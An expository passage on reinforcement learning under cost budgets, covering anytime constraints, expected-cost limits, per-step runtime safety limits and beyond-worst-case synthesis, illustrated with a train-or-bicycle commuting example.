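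Some budgets must hold at every moment, not just at the end. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that must not run out of fuel. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, but fuel bought later can't prevent an empty tank now. With cost cₜ at step t and budget B, the requirement is

P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every step k) = 1.

Their method adds the total cost so far to the state and removes every action that might push that total over the budget. The agent still has to plan ahead, because an action that is safe now, such as driving past the last petrol station, may leave it without a safe action later.

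Randomising never helps under this kind of limit. If a random policy never exceeds the budget, then every action it might take is safe, so the agent can take the best one. Under limits on expected costs, by contrast, randomising is often necessary.

The guarantee has other drawbacks. The best reward can change abruptly with the budget. If the budget in the example falls from 1 to 0.99, the agent can't gamble at all, and its reward drops from 15 to 0. Under a limit on the expected cost, the same change lowers the reward only from 20 to 19.8. Finding the best policy is also NP-hard, and with two or more budgets, even finding one that always stays within them is NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable if total costs can take only a few values, or if the user accepts a small overrun.

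Lowering the limit on the expected cost does not ensure that every episode stays within budget. With a limit of 0.5, an agent in the example could toss a coin to decide whether to gamble twice or not at all. It would earn 10 on average, the same as gambling once, but one episode in eight would exceed the budget of 1.

The guarantee also depends on what the agent subtracts from its budget. If it subtracts the expected cost of 0.5 after each gamble, it will gamble twice and still exceed the budget a quarter of the time. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a version that subtracts actual costs and a "soft" version that relies on estimates of expected costs. The two are the same when nothing is random. Otherwise, the soft version guarantees only that the expected cost is within the limit.

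*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget into a limit on the cost of each action, which the agent checks before acting. A simple version divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 for five steps, the first action may cost at most 2. If it costs nothing, the next may cost at most 2.5. An agent that obeys these limits can't exceed its budget, if it knows each action's cost in advance and always has an action within the limit. But it can't start with a valuable action that costs 5, even if all its later actions would cost nothing.

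### Combining a worst-case limit with a good average

Planning only for the worst case can waste good opportunities. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, therefore combine two requirements in what they call "beyond worst-case synthesis". For a return that should be high, they are

G ≥ b whatever the environment does, and E[G] ≥ m under a given model of chance.

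The floor b doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it still holds if those are wrong. For long-run averages and for shortest paths, Bruyère and colleagues show how to decide whether a finite-memory policy can meet both requirements, and how to construct one if it can.

*Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) explains the idea through commuting. The average travel time is a good basis for deciding whether to buy a car or a rail pass, but on the morning of an important meeting the commuter wants to be sure of arriving on time. Suppose cycling always takes 45 minutes and the train journey takes 30. The train leaves at once with probability 0.9. Otherwise the commuter waits five minutes and tries again, with the same chance. The meeting starts in 60 minutes.

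| Plan | Mean time | Longest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Wait for the train, however long it takes | 30.56 minutes | No limit |
| Try the train up to three times, then cycle | 30.57 minutes | 60 minutes |

The third plan is certain to get the commuter there on time and takes less than a second longer on average than always waiting. It is deterministic, but the commuter has to keep count of the attempts. The guarantee adds so little time because the bicycle is still available after the train has failed to leave three times.

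In Space Traders, a failed teleport or an encounter with pirates ends the mission, so the operator cannot recover from either. To guarantee success, the operator must take the slow route from the start of every mission.
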